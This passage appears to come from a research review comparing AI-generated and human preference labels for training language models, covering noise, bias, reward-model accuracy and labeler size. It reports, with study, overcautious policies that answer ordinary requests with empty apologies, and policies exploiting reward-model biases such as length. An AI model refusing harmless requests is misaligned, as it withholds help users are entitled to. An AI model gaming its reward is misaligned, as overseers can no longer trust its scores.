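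In 2025, Wang and colleagues wrote that they knew of no evidence on whether language models acting as specialists label preferences as well as human specialists do. They noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists for annotation even though these companies had the strongest models. Neither the NVIDIA team nor the two broad dataset comparisons report separate results for medicine or law, where mistaken preferences could be especially harmful.

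### Creative writing and other languages

NVIDIA also used its HelpSteer3 reward models to train policies, starting from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. In WildBench, a language model grades responses to 1,024 real user requests. Training with the reward model built from the English labels raised the score on WildBench's creative tasks from 55.5 to 65.0, while the older HelpSteer2-Preference reward model raised it to 63.6. Human labels clearly helped by this measure, but all the reward models were trained on human labels, so the experiment can't show whether AI labels would have done as well. An AI grader is also a questionable judge of whether people would enjoy a story.

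The reward model trained on labels in other languages had the best RM-Bench score but produced the weakest policy of the three. That policy scored 69.8 on Arena Hard, compared with 87.0 for the policy trained with the English reward model. Length may be part of the reason, because the English reward model was much more biased toward long responses. When the wrong response was made longer, its accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8%, while the other model's fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. A policy that learns to write longer responses may also get higher scores from the AI judge on Arena Hard.

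These results don't show how well the labels work in each language they cover, because RM-Bench and JudgeBench report scores by subject, not by language. There was also no multilingual AI-labeled dataset to compare these labels with, since UltraFeedback, Nectar, INF-ORM and Skywork-Preference contain only English.

Much larger sets of human judgments in other languages are becoming available. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, describe a French government website where anyone can compare two unnamed models. By February 2026 it had collected more than 250,000 votes, and about 89% of its prompts were in French. The team has used the votes for a public ranking of models and has not reported training a policy on them. Such training would face some restrictions, since the responses from proprietary models are available only for analysis and evaluation. The voters are volunteers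 from the general public, as in Chatbot Arena, so their choices may have similar problems with safety.

### Do AI preferences match what people respond to online?

Researchers can also check AI preferences against what people do when nobody has asked them to label anything. For *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. Answers to popular questions get more votes, so they ranked each answer only against others to the same question, then sorted the answers into four levels of engagement.

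They then asked models from four families (DeepSeek, Claude, GPT and Llama) to write an answer aimed at each level. In this study, "AI preference" means the qualities a model adds when it aims for more engagement, rather than which of two finished responses it chooses as a labeler.

Another language model scored every answer for logic (claims, evidence and explicit reasoning), affect (emotional appeal) and expression (memorable wording). Its scores closely matched human scores on a sample of 100 questions. When the models aimed for higher engagement, they added more explicit reasoning. Among the real answers, those with more emotional appeal and memorable wording tended to get more votes, while those with more explicit reasoning tended to get slightly fewer.

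To measure the mismatch, the researchers trained a simple predictor to use these scores to rank answers by engagement. They evaluated it with Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. A predictor trained on AI-written answers had a correlation of 0.947 on other AI-written answers but $-0.073$ on real ones. A predictor trained on real answers still reached 0.759 on AI-written ones.

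In the test closest to preference labeling, language models ranked real answers directly. The average correlations between their rankings and the votes were 0.182 for Claude, $-0.004$ for Llama, $-0.080$ for DeepSeek and $-0.127$ for ChatGPT. They picked the most popular of four answers 8% to 16% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A predictor based on the logic, affect and expression scores had a correlation of 0.359.

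Zhang and colleagues didn't train a policy on AI preferences, so any conclusion about such a policy is an inference. If an AI labeler judges online answers as these models did, a policy trained on its labels would probably learn to add more explanation and structure to its answers, and the extra explanation wouldn't earn it more votes on these sites.

Ordinary human labels probably would not fix this. The researchers also showed 100 annotators pairs that each contained an AI-written answer and a real one, and asked which answer they would prefer to like or endorse. The annotators chose the AI-written answer in 60.4% of comparisons (95% interval 52.0% to 68.3%), even though they nearly always recognized the real answer as the more human one. Paid or instructed labelers may therefore share some of the AI's preferences when they see two answers side by side. Votes also depend on things like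 a good joke or an early reply, which a developer may not want an assistant to optimize for.

### Where AI labels match and where they fall short

How carefully the human labels were made seems to explain these results better than whether the feedback came from humans or AI. GPT-4's labels did better than quick judgments by crowdworkers and volunteers, particularly for truthfulness and for being helpful without becoming unsafe. AI-assisted data did no better overall than human data with several filtered judgments per pair, and it did worse on mathematics and code. On safety, however, the mixed datasets were competitive with even NVIDIA's best labels.

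This pattern is tentative. Lambert writes that researchers haven't fully established in which domains AI feedback does better than human data. GPT-4, which labeled UltraFeedback and Nectar, is also far weaker than current models, and a 2026 labeler might close the gap on technical subjects or reverse it. The HelpSteer3 pairs are public, so a current model could relabel all 40,000. Training the same reward model and policy on each set of labels would compare specialist human feedback with AI feedback on the same prompts and responses.

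## Why can labels that agree less with people train an equally good model?

In the Google study, Lee and colleagues found that reward models trained on AI labels predicted held-out human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels, yet the policies trained with the AI-label reward models were as good or better.

| Task | Accuracy with human labels | Accuracy with AI labels | Which policy people preferred |
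|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | About even |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% | About even |
| Harmlessness | 72.1% | 69.7% | AI labels |

No single experiment explains this, but several things probably contribute. Random mistakes largely average out over thousands of labels, and a reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs only loosely predicts how good a policy it will train.

### How many labels random errors cost

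Suppose a share $p$ of people would prefer summary B to summary A. A labeler reports one person's choice but flips it at random with probability $e$. The share of labels that favor B is then

$$p'=(1-e)\,p+e\,(1-p)$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$p'-\tfrac12=(1-2e)\big(p-\tfrac12\big)$$

Random flips therefore multiply B's lead by $1-2e$, so B stays ahead as long as $e$ is below one half. If 80% of people prefer B and the labeler flips 22% of choices, about 67% of the labels still favor B. *ROPO* (2024) proves that flips pull the preferences learned by DPO toward 50% in this way, and the analysis in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) has the same factor.

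A smaller lead is harder to tell apart from chance. With $n$ labels on similar pairs, the standard error of the share favoring B is roughly $1/(2\sqrt n)$. The lead measured in standard errors is therefore about

$$2\sqrt n\,(1-2e)\big(p-\tfrac12\big)$$

To keep this the same as it would be without flips, the number of labels has to grow by a factor of $1/(1-2e)^2$.

PaLM 2 L, the main labeler in the Google study, agreed with human labelers on 78% of summary pairs. If every disagreement were a random flip by the AI, $e$ would be 0.22 and the factor would be $1/0.56^2$, or about 3.2. The study's 92,000 AI labels would then be equivalent to about 29,000 perfect ones. The much smaller PaLM 2 XS agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs. Under the same assumption, its factor would be about 15.5, and 92,000 of its labels would be equivalent to about 5,900 perfect ones.

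These figures are too pessimistic, because they blame the AI for every disagreement. Human labelers make random errors too, and people agreed with each other on only 73% to 77% of pairs in this summarization data. If two labelers independently depart from the consensus at rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, their agreement $a$ satisfies

$$2a-1=(1-2e_1)(1-2e_2)$$

Two people who agree 75% of the time would each have an error rate of about 15%. An AI that agrees with one of them 78% of the time would have a rate of about 10%. By this calculation, the AI labels are less noisy than the human ones, so it is not surprising that the policies tie.

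That comparison favors the AI, though, because its 78% agreement rate comes only from high-confidence pairs, on which people probably agree with each other more often too. If people agreed with each other on 85% of those pairs, the error rates would be about 8% for a person and 16% for the AI. The available numbers aren't enough to show which labeler was noisier.

Some evidence suggests that training averages out mistakes in the labels. The reward model trained on PaLM 2 XS's labels predicted 66.4% of held-out human choices, although the labels matched people's choices only 62.7% of the time. Its test pairs apparently included close calls, which makes the improvement more impressive.

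### Why more labels don't repair a bias

Bias depends on what is in the responses. Suppose 70% of people prefer B because it is short, but an AI labeler likes detail and picks B only 40% of the time. Write $p$ for the human share and $q$ for the AI's. The expected squared error of an estimate of $p$ from $n$ AI labels is

$$(q-p)^2+\frac{q(1-q)}{n}$$

With 100 labels, the second term is 0.0024, and with 10,000 it is 0.000024. The first term is 0.09 either way. More labels only increase the reward model's confidence that A is better.

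Adding a few human labels doesn't help much either. If people supplied 5% of the labels in this example, the share favoring B would rise from 40% to 41.5%. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* says that such a mixture may even reinforce the bias, and instead uses the human labels to estimate the bias and subtract it.

Reinforcement learning can make a bias worse. If the reward model consistently overrates long summaries, the policy can raise its reward by writing longer ones. Random errors are harder to exploit, but heavy optimization eventually exploits them too, as happened with the noisy labels in *AlpacaFarm*.

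AI labelers have biases. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that AI judges favor long responses, responses in certain positions, and responses from their own model family. The Google researchers averaged over both orders, which mostly corrects the position bias but not the other two. For image generation, *DeDPO* (2026) found that a vision-language model's disagreements with people followed identifiable patterns, so methods designed for randomly flipped labels were a poor fit.

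The Google results don't show how much of the accuracy gap came from bias. Lee and colleagues could have tested this by training reward models on a quarter, half and all of the labels. A gap that closed as the labels increased would point to noise, while a constant gap would point to bias. The 8-point gap on helpful dialogue, after training on more than 40,000 pairs, looks too large to be only noise, but this is a guess.

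### Whose preferences does the accuracy test reward?

AI labels may differ from one group's preferences in ways that don't matter to another group. The accuracy test favored the human labels because the same pool of labelers supplied both those labels and the test's answers, but different people judged the finished policies. If OpenAI's labelers slightly preferred a certain kind of phrasing and the later raters didn't, learning that preference would have raised the reward model's accuracy without improving the policy's win rate.

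Harmlessness is the most plausible case. A reward model that learned the crowdworkers' tendency to reward evasive answers would predict their held-out choices well, but it wouldn't necessarily be better at recognizing harm. The human-label reward model was 2.4 points more accurate than the AI-label one, but the policy trained with it had a harmless rate 12 points lower.

Random noise in the held-out choices can't explain the gap, though, because it pulls both accuracies toward 50%, which makes the gap look smaller. If each test label has a 15% chance of differing from the consensus, the 5-point gap on summaries would be about 7 points if measured against the consensus.

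The AI labels may also have made up for some of their errors by carrying more information. A graded label of 0.60 reports directly how strongly the labeler leans toward B. Estimating that lean from plain choices, with a standard error of five percentage points, would take

$$\frac{0.6\times0.4}{0.05^2}=96$$

separate choices. The extra information is about the AI's preferences, biases included, so it helps only to the extent that those resemble people's. The human labelers had also rated their confidence on a nine-point scale, but the reward model apparently learned only from which summary they chose.

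### A test of whether agreement matters

Lee and colleagues trained two summarization policies that differed only in whether the AI labels came from the bare prompt or the study's usual detailed one.

| Labeling prompt | Labeler agreement | Reward model accuracy | Win rate against SFT | Length-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 76.1% | 77.9% | 63% | 59% |
| Detailed, with rationale | 78.0% | 74.2% | 67% | 63% |

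In a direct comparison, people preferred the policy trained on labels from the detailed prompt 59% of the time, or 55% after adjusting for length. The 59% differs significantly from an even split. The labels that agreed more with people produced the better policy but the less accurate reward model.

The better labels trained a less accurate reward model, which seems odd. This may be because the bare prompt did better on close pairs, which the agreement figures leave out but the reward model test apparently included.

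The detailed prompt may also have produced a more useful reward in ways that neither measure captures. If writing a rationale made the labels more extreme, as it did in *Constitutional AI*, the reward model would have learned larger gaps between good and bad summaries and given the policy a stronger signal. This is speculation, because Lee and colleagues don't report how confident the two sets of labels were.

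The experiment compares only two policies, so it is weak evidence that agreement matters. The difference in agreement is under two points on a sample of 3,000 to 4,000 pairs, and the detailed prompt had the highest agreement of the eleven tried, so some of its lead may be luck. Win rates also vary between evaluations. With the same detailed prompt, the win rate against SFT was 67% here and 71% in the main experiment. That difference is as large as the gap between the two prompts' win rates, so the direct comparison is more trustworthy. Lee and colleagues say more experiments are needed.

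The experiment shows that the more accurate of two reward models can produce the worse policy. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this is common.

### Does an accurate reward model train a better policy?

The answer depends partly on how developers use the reward model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models on picking the best of four responses. Each reward model then chose among 16 responses that a fixed model had written to prompts from other benchmarks. Accuracy on the first test correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the responses chosen in the second.

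Benchmark scores were a much weaker guide to the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train Tülu 3 8B, an open SFT model, with PPO. The worst reward models produced worse policies, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of about the same quality, close to what DPO achieved with the same preference data. For each reward model, the researchers reported the best saved version across several training settings, which may have hidden some differences.

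Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. These had started from a different version of the model than the policy had, or had trained on different kinds of prompts. The Google study avoided both mismatches. If Malik and colleagues' result carries over, a five-point difference in accuracy between two decent reward models could easily make no visible difference to the policies.

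Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a mathematical explanation. Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues measure this by the reward variance over responses $y$ and $y'$ that the current policy writes independently to the same prompt $x$:

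$$\operatorname{Var}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Suppose the policy writes summaries A and B equally often. A reward model that scores them 0.4 and 1.2 produces a reward variance of 0.16, while one that scores them 0.80 and 0.81 produces a variance of 0.000025. Both rank B first, so they are equally accurate on this pair, but the second provides almost no signal for changing the policy. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power $-1/3$, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold.

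To test this, they let an existing reward model stand in for true human preferences. They made a copy that ranked every response identically but squeezed the scores together, so that it was perfectly accurate but had low variance. A small policy trained with this copy improved more slowly than policies trained with much less accurate reward models, including one that was right on only 66% of pairs written by the starting policy. (All the rewards had been put on a common scale first.)

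After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and $-0.28$ with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation comes from a handful of reward models, including the one built to be accurate but slow, so it isn't a general rule. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy matters more in longer training, because inaccurate rewards stop helping sooner and may start to do harm.

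Lee and colleagues don't report the variance of their reward models, so it isn't clear whether this helped the models trained on AI labels. Graded labels near 0.5 would tend to bring reward scores closer together, but so would inconsistent human choices.

### Errors that don't hurt

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that, in a simplified setting, a wrong score has little effect if the starting policy is very unlikely to write the response that received it. A wrong score is also usually harmless if it is below the average for the policy's responses, because training pushes the policy away from that response anyway.

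Held-out accuracy counts these errors in full. OpenAI's older models wrote many of the summaries in the Google study's test pairs, so a reward model could lose accuracy by misjudging summaries that PaLM 2 XS would rarely produce.

Labeling errors can even help training. In one simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8, and all the others had $-1$. When the mediocre response was much more likely at the start, a policy trained on the true rewards settled on it and stalled for a long time. When the mediocre response was mislabeled as $-1$ too, the policy moved straight to the best one. For the post about the beach date, a labeler that was too harsh on a bland but passable summary might likewise push the policy toward a better one sooner.

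Shang and colleagues also trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true reward was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. Ignoring errors that were harmless according to their theory usually raised the correlation, but it stayed below 0.4. Like Razin and colleagues, they used a reward model in place of human preferences, though the pattern was similar when a GPT model judged the responses.

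The choice of test pairs may explain some of these weak correlations. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual preferences, reports that its scores correlate significantly better with policy quality than those of other benchmarks, for both best-of-$n$ sampling and PPO.

### When the less accurate AI judge wins

The closest parallel to the Google puzzle comes from creative writing. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) first trained a large language model to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes. This model, the reference judge, agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then trained smaller judges on its labels. Some reasoned before choosing a story, and others only answered.

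The judges that reasoned agreed more with the reference judge at every size. But when the small judges labeled new pairs of stories during DPO training, the policies trained with answer-only judges reached a higher peak rating from the same reference judge in seven of eight matched comparisons. The average lead was 126 Elo points, though it was clearly larger than chance in only five of the eight comparisons.

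The two kinds of judge also differed in training method, so comparing saved versions of a single judge is cleaner. One version of a reasoning judge agreed with the reference on 79.2% of pairs and a later version on 82.3%, but the earlier version trained the better policy.

A judge can therefore agree less with a reference and still train a policy that the same reference rates more highly. This doesn't show that people would like the stories more. When Raychev and colleagues had a different AI judge compare stories from the two kinds of policy, it preferred those from the answer-only policies in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of the answer-only policy's stories began with the same line.

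## Must the AI labeler be larger than the model it trains?

The labeler does not have to be larger than the model it trains. In the Google study, a labeler the same size as the policy trained a summarizer nearly as good as the one trained by the much larger PaLM 2 L. In later studies, labelers trained useful policies a hundred times their size. But some small models with no training as judges have failed badly, sometimes doing worse than random guessing. The labeler's skill at judging the task seems to matter more than its size relative to the policy.

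### The same-size experiment

Lee and colleagues repeated their summarization experiment with a labeler the same size as the policy, PaLM 2 XS, and kept the rest of the setup the same. Human raters preferred the resulting policy to the SFT model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained on PaLM 2 L's labels. These win rates correspond to Elo leads of about 131 and 156 points, so the same-size labeler produced roughly five-sixths as much improvement as the larger one. After adjustment for length, both win rates are 59%.

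The three-point gap has a p-value of 0.07, so a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time if the two policies were equally good. This misses the usual 5% threshold, but it is closer to weak evidence for the larger labeler than to evidence of a tie. A three-point gap with this p-value suggests about 1,500 ratings per comparison, which matches 500 prompts with three raters each. If the test treated those ratings as independent, the gap is less certain than the p-value implies. Lee and colleagues don't report a direct comparison of the two policies, which would have been more sensitive.

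The experiment is not a strict case of self-improvement, in which a model gets better using only its own judgments. The labeler and the policy had the same number of parameters but different training. The labeler was a version of PaLM 2 XS that could already follow many kinds of instructions, while the policy started from PaLM 2 XS fine-tuned on Reddit summaries. The labels may have passed on skills that the policy's own training had not provided. Human labels also helped the researchers choose the labeling prompt. (In a separate dialogue experiment with a direct judge reward, the judge was the policy's own starting checkpoint.)

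### Agreement and position bias by size

The similar win rates are surprising because PaLM 2 XS was a much worse labeler by the usual measure. The table compares three sizes of PaLM 2 labeling summaries with the same prompt. "Same position" is the share of pairs on which the model chose the same position after the researchers swapped the two summaries. The last column is an estimate, explained below.

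| Labeler | Labeler agreement | Same position | Position usually favored | Estimated agreement on other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 18% | First | 84% |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% | Second | 80% |
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% | Second | 79% |

PaLM 2 XS's preference depended on the order of the summaries in 56% of pairs, and it favored the one shown second in 99% of those cases. This may explain most of its low agreement with people. If we assume that a model's final label was no better than a coin flip whenever its preference depended on order, PaLM 2 XS would have matched people by chance on $0.56\times0.5$, or 28%, of all pairs. To reach 62.7% overall, it would have had to agree with people on about 79% of the pairs it judged consistently. The same calculation gives 84% for PaLM 2 L, so the gap between the two models shrinks from 15 points to 5. This comparison somewhat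 favors the smaller model, because the pairs it judged consistently were probably the easier ones.

Averaging over both orders removes position bias in a simple model of how the labeler chooses. Let $s$ be how strongly the labeler favors summary B for its content, in log-odds, and let $b$ be the amount it adds for whichever summary comes first. The averaged label for B is

$$\tfrac12\big[\sigma(s+b)+\sigma(s-b)\big]$$

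The average is above one half whenever $s$ is positive, however large the position bias, so it always favors the summary whose content the labeler prefers. But the bias weakens the label. If $s=0.4$, an unbiased labeler would give B a probability of 0.60. With a strong preference for the second position, $b=-2$, the labeler gives B a probability of 0.17 when B comes first and 0.92 when it comes second. The average is 0.54, and training on it pushes the reward gap toward 0.17 instead of 0.40.

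A small error in either probability can flip a label this close to one half. The formula also assumes that $s$ is the same in both orders, but PaLM 2 writes a new rationale each time, and swapping the summaries could change what the rationale covers. Other biases, such as a preference for long summaries, remain.

A wrong label of 0.46 counts as a full error in the agreement figure, but in training it pushes the reward model only slightly in the wrong direction. If many of PaLM 2 XS's errors were this small, its labels were more useful for training than its 62.7% agreement rate indicates. Lee and colleagues don't report how the labels were distributed, so this is only a possible explanation.

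### When a 7B labeler failed

Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, found a case in which same-size labels hardly helped. The model being trained was Meta's LLaMA-7B, and the labelers were LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-30B, with 7 and 30 billion parameters. Neither labeler had been trained beyond pretraining.

The researchers were mainly testing RLCD, an alternative to AI labeling. A model answers each prompt twice, once with a cue such as "harmless response" and once with "harmful response". The method then records the first answer as preferred, without a judge. The baseline was ordinary RLAIF, in which the labeler followed the Constitutional AI principles or similar instructions.

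GPT-4 compared the policies' answers on 1,000 test prompts for each task. It did not compare the RLAIF policies with the original LLaMA-7B, but it compared RLCD with both, so the Bradley-Terry model can estimate how often the RLAIF policies would beat the original. On harmlessness, for example, the RLCD policy beat the original model 82.8% of the time and the policy trained on 7B labels 84.8% of the time. By this estimate, the 7B-labeled policy would beat the original model only 46% of the time.

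| Task | Reward model accuracy, 7B labels | Reward model accuracy, 30B labels | Estimated win rate over original model, 7B labels | Estimated win rate over original model, 30B labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 35.6% | 45.7% | 46% | 71% |
| Helpfulness | 60.6% | 66.2% | 63% | 83% |
| Story outlines | n/a | n/a | 46% | 69% |

The estimated win rates have margins of error of up to about seven points, so 46% is not clear evidence of harm. It does suggest that training on the 7B labels brought no improvement on two of the three tasks. Human raters, who judged 200 examples per comparison, gave similar results. On harmlessness, they favored RLCD over the policy trained on 7B labels at least as strongly as over the original model. With 30B labels, the RLAIF policy came close to RLCD on all three tasks.

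That reward model's 35.6% accuracy is below the 50% expected from guessing, so random error can't explain it. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small model asked which response is "less harmful" may react to the word "harmful" and pick the more harmful one. Another possible cause is that several of the principles also ask for helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness.

Adding worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy on harmlessness to 40.6% for the 7B model's labels and 57.0% for the 30B model's labels. But the policy trained on those 30B labels gave nearly the same empty apology to every prompt. When a user mentioned that they had just flown from Los Angeles to Atlanta, it replied that it wasn't sure how to help. The researchers suspect that the examples, which dealt only with harm, outweighed the requests for helpfulness.

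The 7B labeler also did poorly on pairs designed to differ clearly. Yang and colleagues had the labelers relabel these RLCD pairs. GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the original automatic labels to the one trained on LLaMA-7B's choices in 86% to 89% of comparisons on the main measure for each task. With LLaMA-30B as the labeler, the two policies were about equal on harmlessness and helpfulness, and the one trained on the relabeled data did better on outlines.

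LLaMA-7B could write a better and a worse answer on request, but it could not reliably tell them apart afterward. This runs against the common view that judging an answer is easier than writing one.

Several differences between the studies could explain why PaLM 2 XS succeeded where LLaMA-7B failed. PaLM 2 XS had learned to follow instructions, and it wrote a rationale before choosing, whereas LLaMA-7B had to answer immediately. The tasks also differed, and the Google researchers did not test labels from a same-size model on harmlessness. Rounding LLaMA-7B's labels to plain choices still left the policies trained on them far behind RLCD, so graded labels close to one half were probably not the main problem. Lee and colleagues don't give PaLM 2 XS's parameter count, so it may also have been the more capable model.

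### Labelers smaller than the policy

Tao and Li's study used OPT-125M, an open model from Meta with 125 million parameters, to label data for policies of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. Although OPT-125M is far smaller than LLaMA-7B, its labels worked about as well as human ones. The main difference from LLaMA-7B is that OPT-125M had first trained on human labels.

Tao and Li trained the labeler with DPO. To label a new pair, it picked the response whose probability DPO had raised more relative to the labeler's SFT version. This measure is $h_\theta(x,y)$ in the DPO loss, so Tao and Li did not need to prompt the labeler to compare the responses.

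For summaries, the researchers trained the labeler on 46,000 human-labeled pairs and had it label another 46,000. For dialogue, they varied the human-labeled share from one half to one sixteenth (about 6,250 of 100,000 pairs). Even with the smallest share, the policy scored close to one trained on human labels.

The AI labels agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of dialogue pairs. To see whether the disagreements were just random noise, Tao and Li also flipped human labels at random until the agreement rate was the same. All the policies started from OPT-1.3B, and a separate reward model scored them.

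| Labels | Agreement with human labels | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | n/a | 2.2 |
| Human | 100% | 4.63 |
| OPT-125M | 60.6% | 4.84 |
| Human, with random flips | 60.6% | 3.91 |

The labeler's errors did much less damage than the same number of randomly flipped labels because they fell mostly on pairs of responses close in quality. When OPT-125M's choice matched the human choice, the scoring model rated it 2.27 points above the rejected response on average. When the two differed, OPT-125M's choice scored only 0.36 points lower than the human choice on average, and it scored higher in 44% of those cases.

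Human labels scored lower than AI labels in the table, but the difference may be due to chance. Over five random splits of the data, the averages were 4.81 for the AI labels and 4.67 for the human ones, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14. The standard error of the difference is about 0.23, which is larger than the difference.

Tao and Li also compared labelers of different sizes for the same policy. OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B and Llama-3-8B were first trained on human labels, and the labels they then produced gave similar results. GPT-4, given only the Google study's prompt, did slightly worse than OPT-125M. This doesn't show that the small model is a better judge in general, because it had been trained on the same crowdworkers' choices as the human-label policy and GPT-4 had not.

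### Giving confident labels more weight

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, changed this method in two ways. They trained the labeler as an ordinary reward model, and they made its confident labels count for more. If the labeler scores the two responses $\Delta$ apart, the pair's loss gets the weight

$$C=2\big(\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac12\big)$$

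A gap of 0.2 gives a weight of about 0.10, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.76, so pairs that leave the labeler nearly undecided have little effect.

The labelers were OPT-125M, with 125 million parameters, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, with half a billion. They trained on human labels for 30% of the response pairs, then labeled the other 70% for policies of up to 14 billion parameters. All the policies trained with DPO on the same pairs. The table gives the share of test prompts on which a separate reward model scored the policy's response above the SFT model's, averaged over dialogue, summaries and UltraFeedback.

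| Labeler and policy | Original labels | AI labels | AI labels weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M, OPT-13B | 58.4% | 57.9% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-14B | 73.7% | 74.8% | 75.6% |

Afzali and colleagues call the original labels human, but those in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4. The unweighted AI labels performed close to the original ones, and the weighted labels did slightly better. In another test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.2% on dialogue when trained with weighted labels and 72.7% when trained on the full set of human labels. OPT-1.3B did worse with the weighted labels, scoring 69.9% compared with 71.9% for the human labels.

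The advantage also shrank as the policies grew. On dialogue, the Qwen policy with 1.5 billion parameters gained about 10 points from weighted AI labels instead of human ones, while the one with 14 billion gained about 2.

These results come from single training runs, and the paper gives two different scores, 61.8% and 71.1%, for what appears to be the same Qwen policy trained on human dialogue labels. That difference is larger than most of the gains. The gains may also come more from the weighting than from the labels, since the researchers gave every original label full weight. They also trained each SFT model to imitate the responses its own labels favored. If they then compared each policy with its own SFT model, as they seem to have done, a weaker SFT model would make the policy look better.

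The paper gives better evidence on the effect of size among labelers trained on human labels. Average agreement with people rose from 62.5% for Qwen2.5-0.5B to 65.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, a gain of about three points for a model fourteen times larger. Errors in the human labels make the measured gain smaller than the true one. If those labels departed from the consensus 20% of the time, the two models would agree with the consensus about 71% and 76% of the time. Even that five-point gap is small compared with the effect of training method on OPT-125M. In the same paper, that model's agreement on dialogue was 63.8% when it was trained as a reward model and 52.1% when it was trained with Tao and Li's method.

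### OpenAI's weak-to-strong study

An older experiment gave a less encouraging result for preference labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) had small models supervise large ones, as a stand-in for people who could one day supervise models more capable than themselves.

For each task, they fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and used it to label new examples. They then fine-tuned a large model on those labels, and another copy of the large model on correct ones. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

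$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{large model with weak labels}-\text{small model}}{\text{large model with correct labels}-\text{small model}}$$

If the small model scores 60%, and the large model scores 70% when trained on the small model's labels and 80% when trained on correct ones, then the large model has recovered half the gap. If it recovers none of the gap, it did no better than the small model.

On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when supervised by a model at roughly the level of GPT-2. Adding a loss term that encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. In reward modeling for ChatGPT, a student at about the level of GPT-3.5 remained far from closing the gap even with the best method. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to models beyond human ability.

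Tao and Li say their results challenge this conclusion because they measured the policy's responses rather than a reward model's accuracy. Both findings can be true. The Google study showed that a less accurate reward model can still train an equally good policy, and Burns and colleagues did not train policies. Their preference data also came from ChatGPT, whose responses were probably harder for a tiny model to judge than those of Anthropic's early assistants.

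A student can beat its supervisor if it fails to copy some of the supervisor's mistakes. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves a version of this for regression, where the labels are numbers. The student's true error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the student's "misfit", its error in reproducing the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's true error is at most 0.06. A student that copies every label has no misfit, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will beat its supervisor. Preference labels don't fit this setting exactly, but the argument gives another reason why random mistakes do less harm than a consistent bias, because the bias is easier to copy.

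*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) returns to reward models, using the same kind of weak supervisor and strong student to study what happens when preferences change between training and testing. This matters for small labelers trained on human labels because, in the studies by Tao and Li and by Afzali and colleagues, those labelers labeled pairs from the same datasets they were trained on.

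### What a labeler needs

The clearest test of size against training is in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026). Galatolo and Beloucif prompted models of different sizes to choose between responses in three datasets. Qwen 3 0.6B's agreement with the labels was within half a percentage point of 50% on all three. Qwen 3 14B agreed with 89.9% of the labels in Nectar and 71.2% of those in UltraFeedback, but only 47.2% of the human labels in Anthropic's dialogue data.

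The next test used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the 0.6B model's internal activations, instead of prompting the model for a judgment. The probe was trained on 500 labeled pairs from each dataset, and its accuracy was 75.3% on Nectar, 62.1% on UltraFeedback and 57.7% on the dialogue data. Apparently, the small model represented some information about which response was better but couldn't use it in its answers.

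Size therefore helped the prompted labelers, but mainly on the two datasets that GPT-4 had labeled. A larger model's greater agreement with another AI is weaker evidence that it agrees with people. The chance-level result on human labels is also suspicious, since PaLM 2 L reached about 70% on pairs from the same collection. The prompt may have been part of the problem, although automatic prompt optimization hardly helped the two smaller models that Galatolo and Beloucif report trying it on.

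The researchers also used the probe to label up to 50,000 more pairs. According to an AI judge, policies trained on these labels did better than policies trained directly on the 500 original labels. The labeler was the policy's own SFT model plus a small classifier, so it was no larger than the policy, and its only additional information came from those 500 labels.

A labeler that is prompted but not trained on human labels must be capable enough to understand the question and apply it to both responses. LLaMA-7B could not do this for harmlessness, but PaLM 2 XS could do it for summaries. Training on human labels greatly lowers the requirement, but the developer still needs people to provide hundreds or thousands of labels. A small labeler trained this way mostly extends human feedback to more pairs of responses.

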